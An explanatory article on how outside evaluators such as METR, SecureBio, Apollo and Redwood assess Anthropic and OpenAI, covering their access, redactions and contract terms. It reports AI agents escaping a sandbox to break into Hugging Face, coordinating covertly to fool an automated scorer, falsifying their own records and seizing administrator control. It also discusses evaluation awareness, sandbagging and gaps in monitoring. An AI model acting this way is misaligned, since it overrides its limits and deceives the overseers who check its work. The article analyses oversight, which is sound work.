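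Anthropic removed five passages from the public version for its usual reasons, the danger of misuse and commercial secrecy. METR read all five and agreed that publishing them would have some downside for Anthropic without telling the public much more about the risk, although it thought Anthropic could have released part of one. Readers of the public version could not have known whether the missing text was damaging, so METR's review was useful even though the passages had little influence on METR's conclusions.

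The answers to METR's questions mattered more. METR asked for clarification or more information on over two dozen points, and some of the answers changed its objections.

| What Anthropic told METR privately | Effect on the review |
|---|---|
| More about its search for training tasks that might reward seeking power, including that the search had failed on 4% of tasks and that staff had checked these | METR downgraded a significant objection to a minor one |
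| Why the model refused fewer requests to help with safety research | METR withdrew a minor objection |
| That the model generally reasoned openly about its cheating in one test | METR withdrew a minor objection |
| That the model scored low on a test of deliberate but very rare failures | METR withdrew a minor objection |
| How its scale and training differed from those of Claude Opus 4.5 | METR doubted that the older model's good behaviour said much about the new one |
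| That a test of secretly completing side tasks had flaws and probably overstated the model's ability | METR worried slightly less about that ability and slightly more about errors in other tests |

Most of these replies helped Anthropic's case, as one would expect if METR's objections had come partly from gaps in the published text. Some did not, which suggests Anthropic was not sharing only convenient facts. Readers cannot check any of the replies, and they know least about one that counted against Anthropic, because METR reworded its objection about scale and training to reveal less of what Anthropic had told it. METR says none of its major conclusions rely on this information.

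METR agreed with Anthropic's overall estimate of the risk but had two major objections to the argument for it. First, METR thought Anthropic had not studied enough whether the model might have recognised that it was being tested and behaved better as a result. METR was therefore uncertain about Anthropic's claim that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide dangerous goals from its tests. Second, METR found little evidence for an upper limit on what the model could do by itself. Access made METR's review more detailed, and in places more sympathetic, but METR still held both objections.

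METR's confidence also depended on public evidence. It wrote that it would have been less sure of the verdict if the public had not already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without major incidents or dramatic new displays of ability, a point METR (2026) repeats in its summary. This kind of evidence is not available before a release, when the developer has to decide whether to go ahead. It is also better evidence about ability than about sabotage, because many users trying to get the most out of a model would probably discover a remarkable new skill, but successful sabotage might not cause any visible incident for a long time.

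Anthropic revised its report after seeing a draft of METR's review. In a second review, of the version it received on 3 March, METR dropped two significant objections, six minor ones and one that private correspondence had already settled. It also moved from "mostly agree" to "agree" on Anthropic's claim that its current training methods were relatively unlikely to produce a model with dangerous goals. Its verdict on the overall risk did not change.

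A developer can answer an objection by adding evidence or by rewording the claim, so the shorter list of objections does not necessarily mean that anyone had learned more about the model. A more modest claim makes the report more accurate without making the model any safer. METR published both reviews and recommended the first, which covers the report as Anthropic originally sent it. Readers can therefore see what outside criticism changed. If METR had published only the second, Anthropic's reasoning would have looked stronger than it was before the review.

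### The May review of automated research

METR also reviewed Anthropic's argument that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. The argument rested mainly on the survey of 16 employees. METR found the survey's unpublished questions too coarse to rule out a substantial risk. Besides the questions, METR received an internal critique, some results from Anthropic's monitoring for signs that AI was speeding up its research, and details of how the company had followed up with survey participants.

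These details corrected a mistake in METR's own work. Five employees had at first given worrying answers: three thought the model could probably be made into a replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, and two thought this was already possible. In March, METR wrote that all five changed their answers after Anthropic contacted them. By May, it knew that one of them had never directly answered the question. METR had repeated an inaccurate account even though it had been involved in the process for weeks, read the redacted passages, and asked more than two dozen questions. The mistake was corrected only after someone looked at the survey's records.

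In March, METR had also suspected that the follow-up conversations put pressure on the five to change their minds. After reading Anthropic's summaries, it saw no reason to think the pressure had been strong, though it had not seen the conversations themselves.

METR still found the survey badly framed. In the opening lines, Anthropic told staff it would use their answers to decide whether the model had reached the threshold. The key question was in a table of abilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months", which might have nudged people towards a reassuring answer. METR also objected to the argument built on the survey. Anthropic treated the full automation of AI research as the danger sign, but progress could still speed up enormously if AI did all the engineering and experiments while people only chose the general direction. Anthropic also assumed, without argument, that AI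 research would be automated before other dangerous kinds of research.

METR said it would probably have disagreed that the risk was very low if it had relied only on Anthropic's published report. Anthropic's private evidence, which included examples of the model's mistakes and an analysis of how staff used it, made the risk look meaningfully lower, but METR still considered the evidence insufficient to support the conclusion. METR agreed only because of outside evidence, which consisted of its own test results and the lack of any credible report, after months of public use, that the model was automating a dangerous field of research.

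The evidence that settled METR's verdict came from outside Anthropic. With its privileged access, METR found that Anthropic's conclusion was correct but rested on a weak argument. This matters because Anthropic may use the same kind of argument for a more capable model, before the public has had months to try it. METR added that without the outside evidence it would have asked Anthropic for much more information, so private evidence might have been enough if METR had needed to rely on it.

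METR changed little in the updated version of its review. It removed one significant objection and one minor one because it expected Anthropic to correct its account of the participant who had not answered, and to make clear that the survey asked only about "modest" improvements to the software around the model. METR (2026) again recommended the original version to readers. Anthropic redacted nothing from either version.

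Both reviews had limited coverage. The contents page of Anthropic's full February document lists an "[Appendix redacted]", so readers know that an appendix is missing but not what it is about. METR's May review covered only the section on automated research and did not assess whether Anthropic was right to withhold the unpublished evidence behind that section. The review took about seven weeks, and by the time METR published it, Anthropic had a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, to which the review's conclusions did not apply.

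In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from very low to low, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The change shows how quickly a reassuring verdict can go out of date, though METR may still have been right in March, because the new estimate included later models.

### SecureBio and biological risks

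METR did not review the chemical and biological weapons parts of Anthropic's February report, saying it lacks the expertise. SecureBio has done a pilot review of an Anthropic risk report in this area. As in METR's review, the idea is for the assessor to see the unpublished data behind the developer's conclusion, ask follow-up questions and publish its own view of the risk.

Access to the data can matter a lot here because much of the evidence is expert opinion. Suppose a developer writes that experts found its model little help in planning a biological attack. A reviewer with the individual ratings can see how many experts the developer asked and whether any of them strongly disagreed, which a reader of the summary cannot. Access should change the verdict if the ratings contradict the summary, and otherwise it gives outsiders better grounds for believing the same verdict. In either case,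 the reviewer learns nothing about an ability that the developer never tested.

Some assessments require access to the model itself. SecureBio tested two pre-release versions of GPT-5.5 from 2 to 9 April 2026. SecureBio says in its statement of principles that it asks for helpful-only versions without filters. It reports which versions it received and says so if its access was inadequate.

SecureBio also guards against developers training a model on its test questions, deliberately or by accident. It keeps some questions private and compares the model's scores on those with the model's scores on the shared questions. If a model got 80% of the shared questions right but only 50% of the equally difficult private ones, SecureBio would suspect a leak. It gives developers only overall scores, which makes it harder for them to train a model to answer particular questions.

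A developer that wanted to appear safe could also lower a score deliberately by training its model to fail questions about pathogens. Private questions would help to detect this too, unless the model had learned to fail on the whole subject. In that case, an assessor would need to fine-tune the model to find out what it still knew, and few assessors have had the access or time to do so.

SecureBio publishes its own report or statement alongside the developer's when it considers disclosure appropriate, to stop others from taking its findings out of context. METR had no right to do this when it tested GPT-4. An independent report lets readers compare the assessor's own words with the developer's summary.

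### Hazards of testing

Tests of dangerous abilities can themselves cause harm. A hacking test, for example, should run on a practice network with no route to real computers. If someone configures the network wrongly, the model may attack real systems while the testers think it is doing an exercise. Accounts of a misconfigured evaluation environment in the summer of 2026 attributed it to Irregular, the cybersecurity tester. If those accounts are right, expertise in a test's subject does not guarantee that the test is safe. An independent check of the environment before the test, and a person ready to stop it, would reduce the danger, but both take time that an assessor with a one-week window may be reluctant to spend.

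People given access to unrestricted models can also misuse them. Anthropic disclosed in its August report that contractors had used its models with the biological weapons filters switched off. According to The Next Web, Anthropic admitted that before April 2026 a malicious person could probably have got a job with one of its suppliers, for instance as a red-teamer, someone who deliberately tries to make a model misbehave. Anthropic used Claude Sonnet 5 to search the affected conversations, and the model flagged 1,197 as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 62 came from neither those teams nor red-teaming. Staff read all 62, along with 30 random red-teaming transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

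The figures imply that 378 flagged conversations came from red-teaming (1,197 − 757 − 62). If the random 30 came from this group and five of the 378 were real attempts at misuse, staff would have had about a 66% chance of missing all five. Reading more transcripts would help only to a limited extent, because red-teamers are supposed to ask harmful questions and an impostor's questions might look the same. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short.

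Outside assessors who ask for unfiltered models need to control who can use them. They also have to protect their own tests, since a good set of questions and answers about making a pathogen could help someone make one. SecureBio withholds hazardous material from its public reports, does not give companies the solutions to its private tests, and reserves the right to change or refuse an evaluation if protections against misuse are inadequate.

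## Investigations inside company offices

An assessor who works in a developer's offices, on the developer's own computers, does not need to protect unfiltered models or confidential records elsewhere. Charnock and colleagues count this among the main arguments for embedded assessment. Remote assessors often need login credentials that work over the internet, and anyone who steals them gets the same access. METR (2026) reported that in May 2026, hackers who may have wanted access to frontier models probed its public systems and tried to trick its staff into giving up passwords. Around the same time, METR accidentally exposed a database tool with a bug that could have let outsiders read unpublished evaluation data. METR believes the attackers obtained nothing sensitive.

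### What assessors can see on site

A developer can send a remote assessor a copy of its monitoring system, but the assessor can't easily tell whether the copy matches the one in use, and the original may change the following week. An assessor on site can run test traffic through the live system and see what it catches.

Charnock and colleagues give an example of how a published figure can obscure a gap in monitoring. OpenAI had reported that its monitoring missed less than 0.1% of one category of internal agent traffic, but the monitors that read models' reasoning were not running on the cybersecurity tests from which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. The figure may have been correct for the traffic it covered, and an outsider would have had no reason to ask about the rest.

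Working practices are also easier to observe in person. A written policy may require a reviewer to look at every alert, but an assessor with access to the queue can see how long alerts wait and how many a filter discards before anyone reads them.

Versions of a model saved partway through training can be just as informative. During one training run of OpenAI's o3, the rate at which the model mentioned in its reasoning that it was being tested rose from 2% to over 20%. Such reasoning can later disappear from view while the underlying tendency remains, so tests of the finished model might miss that tendency.

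Assessors working in a company's office can get answers from staff immediately, which matters most when each question depends on the last answer. If a reply takes two days by email, a chain of five questions takes ten days, longer than many of the testing periods that remote assessors have had. In person, the same five questions might take an afternoon, which leaves the assessor time to follow unexpected leads.

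In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic and found weaknesses that were new to the company, according to METR (2026). A second investigation, at OpenAI that summer, left a much fuller public record of how access affected the findings.

### Why OpenAI let investigators in

In July 2026, during internal tests of hacking ability, OpenAI's agents bypassed the controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into Hugging Face and parts of OpenAI's own research systems. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the incident mainly to an experimental model that only OpenAI used. The company brought in CrowdStrike, a security firm, to help check what the agents had done to the networks. It also asked METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control untrustworthy AI systems, to assess how the models had behaved, and said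 their work would inform its technical report (OpenAI, 2026).

*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes its methods in unusual detail. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR carried out the investigation with Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood's chief scientist. They reached an agreement with OpenAI on 29 July and planned to spend two days in its offices. OpenAI invited them back twice, for a total of six days.

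The investigators took no payment, but OpenAI gave them roughly $400,000 worth of free use of its GPT-5.6 Sol model. They could not have read the evidence as quickly without the company's help.

The agreement covered seven questions: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, whether they worked together, and whether the test itself had contributed to their misbehaviour. OpenAI asked for the last question, which could have shifted attention from its model to a test that other people had written. The answer was still useful, because about 30% to 40% of the test's target programs were impossible to break into in the required way, which gave the agents assigned to them a strong incentive to cheat.

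One day before the agreement, METR published a proposal for investigating such incidents. According to The Decoder, the proposal's central questions were what motivated the misbehaviour and how training and deployment had produced those motives. Under the agreement, the team could study the agents' reasoning but not how training had produced it. The agreement also excluded OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, the quality of OpenAI's own investigation and the repairs OpenAI planned.

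OpenAI also set the period that the investigators could examine, 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the records came from 7 July or later. But agents had been using unauthorised message boards during training since May, and they continued to compromise OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. The investigators could not examine either activity, so they could not judge whether the Hugging Face attack was exceptional.

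### How the findings changed between visits

In the test, called ExploitGym, an AI agent has to break into a piece of software through a specified flaw. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents that were supposed to work separately. About 1,200 of them found a way to leave one another messages in a shared storage system. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

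In July, The Decoder had summarised OpenAI's account as agents breaking into Hugging Face to steal the test's solutions. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. The agents already had a way to produce correct answers but wrongly believed that the scorer would check how they had obtained them. Nobody could have learned this from Hugging Face's records alone, because the evidence was in the agents' private reasoning. The finding makes the incident somewhat more worrying, since the agents were trying to corrupt the process meant to judge them.

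The investigators had much less evidence at the start than at the end.

| Visit | Main records | What the team could conclude |
|---|---|---|
| 30–31 July | About 280 agent transcripts that OpenAI had selected; the main message archive arrived late on the final day | Nothing with confidence |
| 5–6 August | The same transcripts and an archive of 1.2 million entries, mostly fragments of files | What kinds of messages agents sent, but not how sophisticated their cooperation was |
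| 15–16 August | About 1,300 transcripts | Who wrote most of the messages, how the large projects developed, and that some agents had falsified parts of their records |

OpenAI had chosen the early transcripts by searching for signs of the break-in. This was a sensible way to find the culprits quickly, but it biased the sample, and the transcripts covered only about 30% of the relevant activity. For the last visit, OpenAI simply searched for any agent in the test that had used the main message board.

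The team then checked the larger set by trying to trace 100 randomly chosen messages to their senders. It traced 99 to agents in the set. If those agents had written only 95% of all messages, a random sample of 100 would have included 99 or more of theirs only about 4% of the time. Some transcripts had gaps, so the team estimated that it had a little over 90% of the activity. An AI model did the tracing, but OpenAI had repeated the earlier version of this check on a larger scale and also got roughly 30%.

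The investigators had asked OpenAI for broader data on 3 August but offered to publish without it if they could describe the gap. OpenAI at first chose to have them publish without the data, which was faster. It provided the larger set only after their second draft warned that most of the relevant activity might be missing. Their willingness to publish that warning may have helped them get the data, since a report with such a large gap would have done little for OpenAI's credibility.

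### Relying on AI to read the records

Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens (fragments of text) long. Two million tokens is roughly 1.5 million words, which would take one person 100 hours to read at 250 words a minute. Reading 1,300 transcripts of that length would take 130,000 hours, or about 65 working years.

The team therefore gave most of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents produced more than a thousand pages of analysis, and the investigators could check only part of it. One agent left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. For some topics, including how agents evaded security checks, the investigators searched the final records but had no time to read most of the results.

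GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the models under investigation, accounting for about 5% of the agents in the attack. It often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to submit malicious code with a harmless-sounding description, and GPT-5.6 Sol's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. The investigators did not catch the model lying, but they could not rule it out.

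Wijk and colleagues thought a competent person with enough time would have avoided most of the errors, but they couldn't have finished such an investigation in six days without AI. Repeating part of the analysis with an unrelated model would have helped show which impressions came from GPT-5.6 Sol. An open-weight model could have done this on OpenAI's computers, without sending confidential transcripts to a competitor.

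### Which conclusions the limits weakened

The finding that hundreds of agents cooperated in the attack is well supported because it is based on two sets of records that the investigators could compare. A few mistaken summaries would not overturn it.

The investigators' account of the agents' honesty is less well supported. They found that agents were motivated to deceive the scorer but only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. A model that interprets other agents' behaviour charitably would be especially likely to miss attempts to deceive people. The investigators found falsified command records in 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, and consider this an undercount because their search missed cases they knew about. They saw only small, obvious tests of this kind of falsification, but a skilful forgery would be designed to be hard to spot.

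The message archive has a similar weakness. OpenAI copied it on 20 July, after agents had gained administrator control of the system that held it. The investigators thought it unlikely that agents had altered the messages, but they had no transcripts from those last days to check against.

The biggest unanswered question is what caused the behaviour. OpenAI had cut off access to the experimental model, even for its own researchers, so the team could not run it again. They could not test whether it still cheated when given only solvable tasks, and had to infer the effect of the impossible tasks from what the agents wrote. An OpenAI researcher mentioned that the company had trained agents to cooperate in certain situations, which might explain why they followed one another's requests so readily. Working on site is meant to produce unexpected leads like this, but the agreement did not allow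 the team to pursue it.

The team also never learned why many agents, including the attack's main coordinators, stopped at the same moment early on 12 July. It suspected that some outside process had shut them down. The attack's decline is therefore not evidence that the agents would have stopped by themselves.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report except the general scope and terms of the work. The private version quoted the agents' reasoning more than 100 times, but OpenAI allowed only 30 direct quotations in the public version, so readers have to trust the investigators' paraphrases of the rest. The investigators said OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions apart from the cuts they had marked. They also changed some of the report's emphasis and tone after hearing from the company.

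OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, published the same day, acknowledges that the outside assessment informed its analysis. In a summary of the investigation, Greenblatt (2026) notes that his team did not see OpenAI's report beforehand or check its claims. Where the report and the outside assessment agree about the agents' behaviour, they are not two independent confirmations.

### Seven design questions

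Charnock and colleagues identify seven choices that a developer and an assessor should settle before the work begins. They recommend much more access than the investigators had at OpenAI.

| Question | Recommendation | At OpenAI, July–August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What can assessors examine? | At least the monitoring of internal agents, the limits on those agents, and whether models behave as intended | Agents' behaviour in one incident |
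| How do they gather evidence? | Access to systems, staff and documents equal to that of comparable employees | Records on request and conversations with nine researchers; no direct access to the systems holding the data |
| How long do they stay? | Continuously | Six days |
| When do they investigate? | All the time, with extra work after serious incidents | After the incident |
| What terms apply? | Written rights of access, security rules, protection of independence and legal protection | A short agreement on scope, with broad redaction rights for OpenAI |
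| What do they publish? | A detailed report at least every quarter, with narrow redactions | One detailed report |
| Who hears about serious problems? | A senior safety employee, then the board or another oversight body | OpenAI received a private report |

Assessors with a continuous presence would be especially useful after an incident, because they would already have the necessary permissions and know the systems. The team at OpenAI spent part of its six days working out how the company had assembled its data. Where continuous work isn't yet possible, assessors could visit regularly and return when something important changes. Surprise visits would let assessors see more normal conditions, but a developer would struggle to arrange supervision and secure computers at short notice.

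Embedding also has drawbacks, because assessors may overhear trade secrets or see systems unrelated to their work. Developers can escort them, seat them apart from unrelated teams and require a waiting period before they join a competitor. If the waiting period is long enough, an assessor might be less likely to take secrets to a competitor than an employee who can move there directly.

Legal exposure is harder to remove. After a data breach at Capital One, a US court ordered the bank to hand over a security consultant's report. A developer facing a lawsuit, as OpenAI is, might worry that an assessor's written findings will end up in court. As long as assessments are voluntary, a developer can avoid this risk by refusing them. Charnock and colleagues argue that developers will largely have to accept the risk, since an assessment that could never embarrass anyone would give the public little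 assurance.

The work also takes time from engineers, lawyers and a small pool of qualified assessors, who could otherwise be testing models before release. Charnock and colleagues judge that the benefits substantially outweigh the drawbacks, but they base this judgment on two short engagements and on practice in other industries.

### Continuing work at Anthropic

Anthropic also disclosed three incidents from 2026 in which models broke into other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests, after someone had wrongly left the test machines connected to the internet. An outside investigator could usefully ask why Anthropic did not notice at first, since a company's own account can include only the incidents it has found.

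As of 23 November 2026, METR's list of publications had no report devoted to these incidents, although METR may have covered them elsewhere. The list did include reviews of the sections on misaligned behaviour and automated research in Anthropic's August risk report. METR published the first review on 20 October, only days after Anthropic announced that six METR staff had employee-like access. Because it came so soon after the announcement, that review is weak evidence of what continuous access can add. Better evidence would be a report of something METR noticed on site and would not have known to request from outside.

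### What a small team can establish

Six people can prove that a flaw exists with one clear example, even though they can't examine everything that thousands of employees and their AI agents do. One person did so at Anthropic in March. In October, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood had spent three weeks testing OpenAI's internal monitoring and found several new vulnerabilities. A small team can learn a lot by thoroughly testing a shared monitoring system, because that system may protect work across much of a company.

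A small team can also estimate how common a problem is by checking a random sample of agent sessions. The precision of the estimate depends mainly on the size of the sample, not on how many sessions the company runs. If 1% of sessions broke a rule, a random sample of 300 would include at least one of them 95% of the time (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰), so a team that found none could be fairly confident that the rate was below 1%.

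The same sample would probably miss rare disasters. If one session in a million caused serious harm, the sample would have only a 0.03% chance of including one, yet a company running a hundred million sessions would have about a hundred such sessions. To assess this risk, the team would have to test the controls that should stop them.

Sampling also fails if the records are incomplete or the company chooses them, as the first transcripts at OpenAI showed. Assessors need to draw their own sample and check that the list they draw from is complete. Direct access to live systems helps them do this more than extra staff would.

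Two teams searching separately for flaws could roughly estimate how many remain unfound. Suppose one team finds ten flaws, another finds eight, and four are the same. The second team has found four of the first team's ten, or 40%. If it also found 40% of all flaws, there are about 20 in total. The teams have found 14 different flaws between them, so about six remain. The real number is probably higher, because flaws that are hard for one team to find are usually hard for the other as well.

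Other industries need only a few resident inspectors. Charnock and colleagues note that the US nuclear regulator stations at least two at each plant. But those inspectors check a plant against detailed rules, while AI assessors have few agreed standards and examine systems that may change every week. Six people also can't be expert in everything. METR declined to review Anthropic's work on biological weapons because it lacked the expertise, and adding more staff with the same background would not have helped.

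## The terms of access: who selects, pays and edits

Even a well-qualified team inside a developer's offices can report only what its contract allows. The contract usually determines which systems the assessors may examine, which employees they may question and what the developer may cut from their report. Readers need to know these terms because a reassuring conclusion is weak evidence if the assessors could not have published an alarming one.

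### Promises and negotiations

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow AI development. According to Clubic, the first step in his plan was to embed outside evaluators at Anthropic. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged the same day to give evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI.

At the end of that month, President Trump and leading AI executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI as signatories. Trump called the one-page accord "morally binding". It encourages companies to work with an independent auditor or evaluator but does not specify how the reviews should work, so a company could honour it with a short, narrow review by a firm it had picked.

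Amodei had said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had endorsed "editorial independence". But two people familiar with the talks that followed told Reuters that, as late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish (*Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, carried by The Indian Express). By 8 October, one of the two people said, Anthropic's position seemed to have shifted in its talks with some evaluators.

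Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic said the account did not accurately describe all its discussions, and that evaluators it had already worked with controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications. With new firms, it reserved the right to approve reports while the two sides got to know each other. OpenAI said it was not seeking the right to approve the full text of reports. Its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

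These replies leave much of the Reuters account unrefuted. Anthropic confirmed that it wanted approval rights over some evaluators. OpenAI's reply is inconsistent with a review that METR and Redwood Research had carried out at the company between 21 July and 11 August. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, OpenAI received a 61-page report and the public a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose that it had done so. They had agreed to these terms for a pilot and said they expected more transparency in future.

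The companies' main argument for control is that evaluators working inside their offices could take trade secrets to rivals. Precautions under discussion included having employees watch the evaluators work and barring people embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. The worry is reasonable, since METR works with both Anthropic and OpenAI. But if a developer extended the bar from individuals to whole organisations, a small evaluator would have to rely on a single developer and would lose more by offending it.

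Deciding what should stay secret is hardest when a fact is both commercially valuable and relevant to risk. METR left details about the scale and training of Claude Opus 4.6 out of its objection. Those details were relevant to the model's safety, but competitors would also like to know how Anthropic trains its models.

Reuters also saw a contract that barred an evaluator from publishing a developer's confidential information without consent. Technology companies put similar clauses in most of their supplier contracts. These clauses protect ordinary supplier relationships, but they can keep the public from learning about a danger when the supplier is an evaluator, so standard wording is a poor starting point for evaluators' contracts.

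### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic published its terms on 15 October. It says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that evaluators will see material the company cannot publish and will share "evidence and reasoned conclusions" about the risks. Anthropic sorts the evaluators into three tiers, which NDTV describes in *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*.

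Evaluators in the first tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio is in this tier, reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Second-tier evaluators receive more information and can publish without approval, though Anthropic can still require redactions, which the evaluators can challenge in public. Third-tier evaluators also get employee-like access and have similar publication rights. METR is the only evaluator in the third tier so far.

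Anthropic therefore gives the most freedom to the evaluators it knows best. This protects it from careless newcomers, but newcomers also have the most to gain by pleasing it. Anthropic has said that after the current review it will consider giving SecureBio more access and better publication rights. SecureBio may well ignore that incentive, and under its own principles it favours publishing independently where it considers disclosure appropriate. But if it found something embarrassing and Anthropic withheld approval to publish, the public might never hear of it.

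METR's terms are much stronger. Anthropic cannot veto its findings about risks, incidents or company practices, and can require redactions only in narrow categories. Clubic reports that the two sides set these categories in advance. If METR thinks a redaction is excessive, it can say so publicly without revealing what Anthropic removed.

Customer data, legally privileged communications and the architecture of Anthropic's models are off limits to METR's team. The first two have little to do with most questions about a model's behaviour, but architecture can matter a great deal, as it did to METR's finding about safeguards in the *Frontier Risk Report*. Anthropic worries about leaks because METR also works for other companies, but says it generally tries to share architectural information, after internal approval, when the stakes justify it. METR would have to know enough to ask for the information,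 and Anthropic would judge whether the stakes justified sharing it.

Anthropic also requires the six METR staff to work separately from their colleagues. Even METR researchers who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects cannot see the team's work. The separation limits leaks but makes it harder for those colleagues to check whether the team has adopted Anthropic's outlook.

Aswad (2026) asked in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations* whether Anthropic's approach would produce meaningful oversight. A METR report from November provides some evidence. METR spent several months investigating how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. It concluded that AI capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI doing AI research probably caused most of the acceleration.

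METR was able to publish this alarming conclusion, but according to Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks that might keep progress from accelerating further. METR told readers that the redactions included some of the findings that had most influenced its conclusions about risk. In earlier work, it had usually been able to say that nothing important to its conclusions was missing.

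Readers of the November report therefore know that material is missing and roughly what it concerns, which is much better than an unmarked cut. But they have to take METR's word that it found no bottleneck likely to stop the acceleration. The report is also a weak test of whether Anthropic would tolerate an unwelcome finding, because Anthropic had itself been saying that AI was accelerating its research.

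### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. *Strengthening safety with external testing*, OpenAI's earlier account of its work with outsiders, describes teams applying their own methods to a particular ability of a model, such as hacking or planning laboratory work. The new agreements also cover how OpenAI trains its models and uses them internally, so outsiders can see things that tests before a release would miss.

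Apollo's published terms are the most detailed. Zvi reports that six people will spend four months examining four claims: that training did not reward models for subverting their developers, that demanding tests do not provoke subversion, that models have not attempted subversion during internal use, and that monitoring could detect the reasoning behind such attempts. Apollo will publish two reports, with a list of questions it could not assess.

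METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. METR sets its own priorities within that run, but OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the scope was narrower than METR had proposed. METR and OpenAI have also agreed in principle on a second, broader assessment of OpenAI's monitoring, though they have not settled what it will cover.

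Transluce has six weeks to examine the quality and coverage of OpenAI's own tests of its models' behaviour. It cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The two organisations plan about eight more weeks of work in early 2027, when Transluce would also learn how test results affect decisions to release a model.

Goodfire studies the internal workings of AI models and will help OpenAI monitor and debug training. The work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns. This looks a lot like contract work to Zvi, and he is probably right, because finding faults for the engineers who will fix them is useful but different from informing the public. Zvi also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values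 its independence, but an assessor that might later sell itself to the company it assesses has a reason to stay on good terms with it.

The table compares the two sets of terms about which most is known.

| Term | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices | Whether models could covertly work against OpenAI's intentions, and whether safeguards would detect it |
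| Duration | Anthropic compares the arrangement to permanent inspectors in banks | Four months |
| Systems | Tools roughly equivalent to those of Anthropic's risk teams | Selected models, training data, records and monitoring systems |
| Staff | Anthropic encourages employees to share information as they would with a colleague | OpenAI approves the people Apollo may talk to; Apollo can ask for others |
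| Limits | Customer data, privileged legal material and, by default, model architecture | OpenAI can withhold information on grounds of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property |
| Redactions | Narrow categories; METR can object publicly | Confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable; Apollo can explain the effect |

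OpenAI can also ask its assessors to delay publication. Even a few weeks' delay can matter, because the company may have a more capable model by the time the report appears.

Both companies chose their own assessors, but OpenAI can also, in many cases, approve each member of an assessor's team and the employees they meet, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). A developer could legitimately use this power to keep out someone about to join a competitor, but it could also keep out a researcher who had embarrassed it, and outsiders would struggle to tell which reason applied. The magazine discloses that its parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but Apollo's published terms support the magazine's account of how OpenAI selects staff.

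Mother Jones also objects that OpenAI gave each assessor different terms. OpenAI says that access depends on what each assessment needs. This is a sensible reason for some differences, because a team studying training runs needs different records from one reviewing tests. But it doesn't explain why Apollo is allowed to describe the effect of redactions while Transluce is barred from discussing a whole class of models.

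### Altman's pledge

Many AI safety researchers told Boise State Public Radio that these agreements fall far short of the employee-like access that Altman promised in September. Sydney Von Arx of Nightingale compared the arrangement to being an employee who can discuss company information only with approved coworkers and has no Slack. Zvi adds that none of the four assessors will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety policies.

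OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to people not yet on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads its outside assurance work, said the assessors were getting deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models, chosen because they mattered most for judging its safety claims.

The critics are right on the plain meaning of Altman's words, because ordinary employees do not need permission for each colleague they talk to. ITPro reports that OpenAI presented the agreements as support for its commitments under the White House accord, which is a much easier standard to meet. Zvi points out that OpenAI did not mention Altman's pledge in the announcement. He still welcomes the agreements as a first step, since no law forced OpenAI to invite anyone and the partners are credible. The follow-on work with Transluce and METR's proposed second assessment will show whether OpenAI is widening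 access or doing only what the accord requires.

### What Apollo can do with an interview

Apollo can publish what OpenAI employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it ("attestation") or Apollo can establish it independently. For example, if an engineer told Apollo that OpenAI had switched off one of its monitors for two weeks, Apollo could not publish that on the engineer's word alone.

Apollo can question an engineer whom OpenAI has already approved for interviews. Boise State Public Radio reports that if an unapproved engineer approaches Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. This requirement would probably deter an employee who wanted to speak in confidence.

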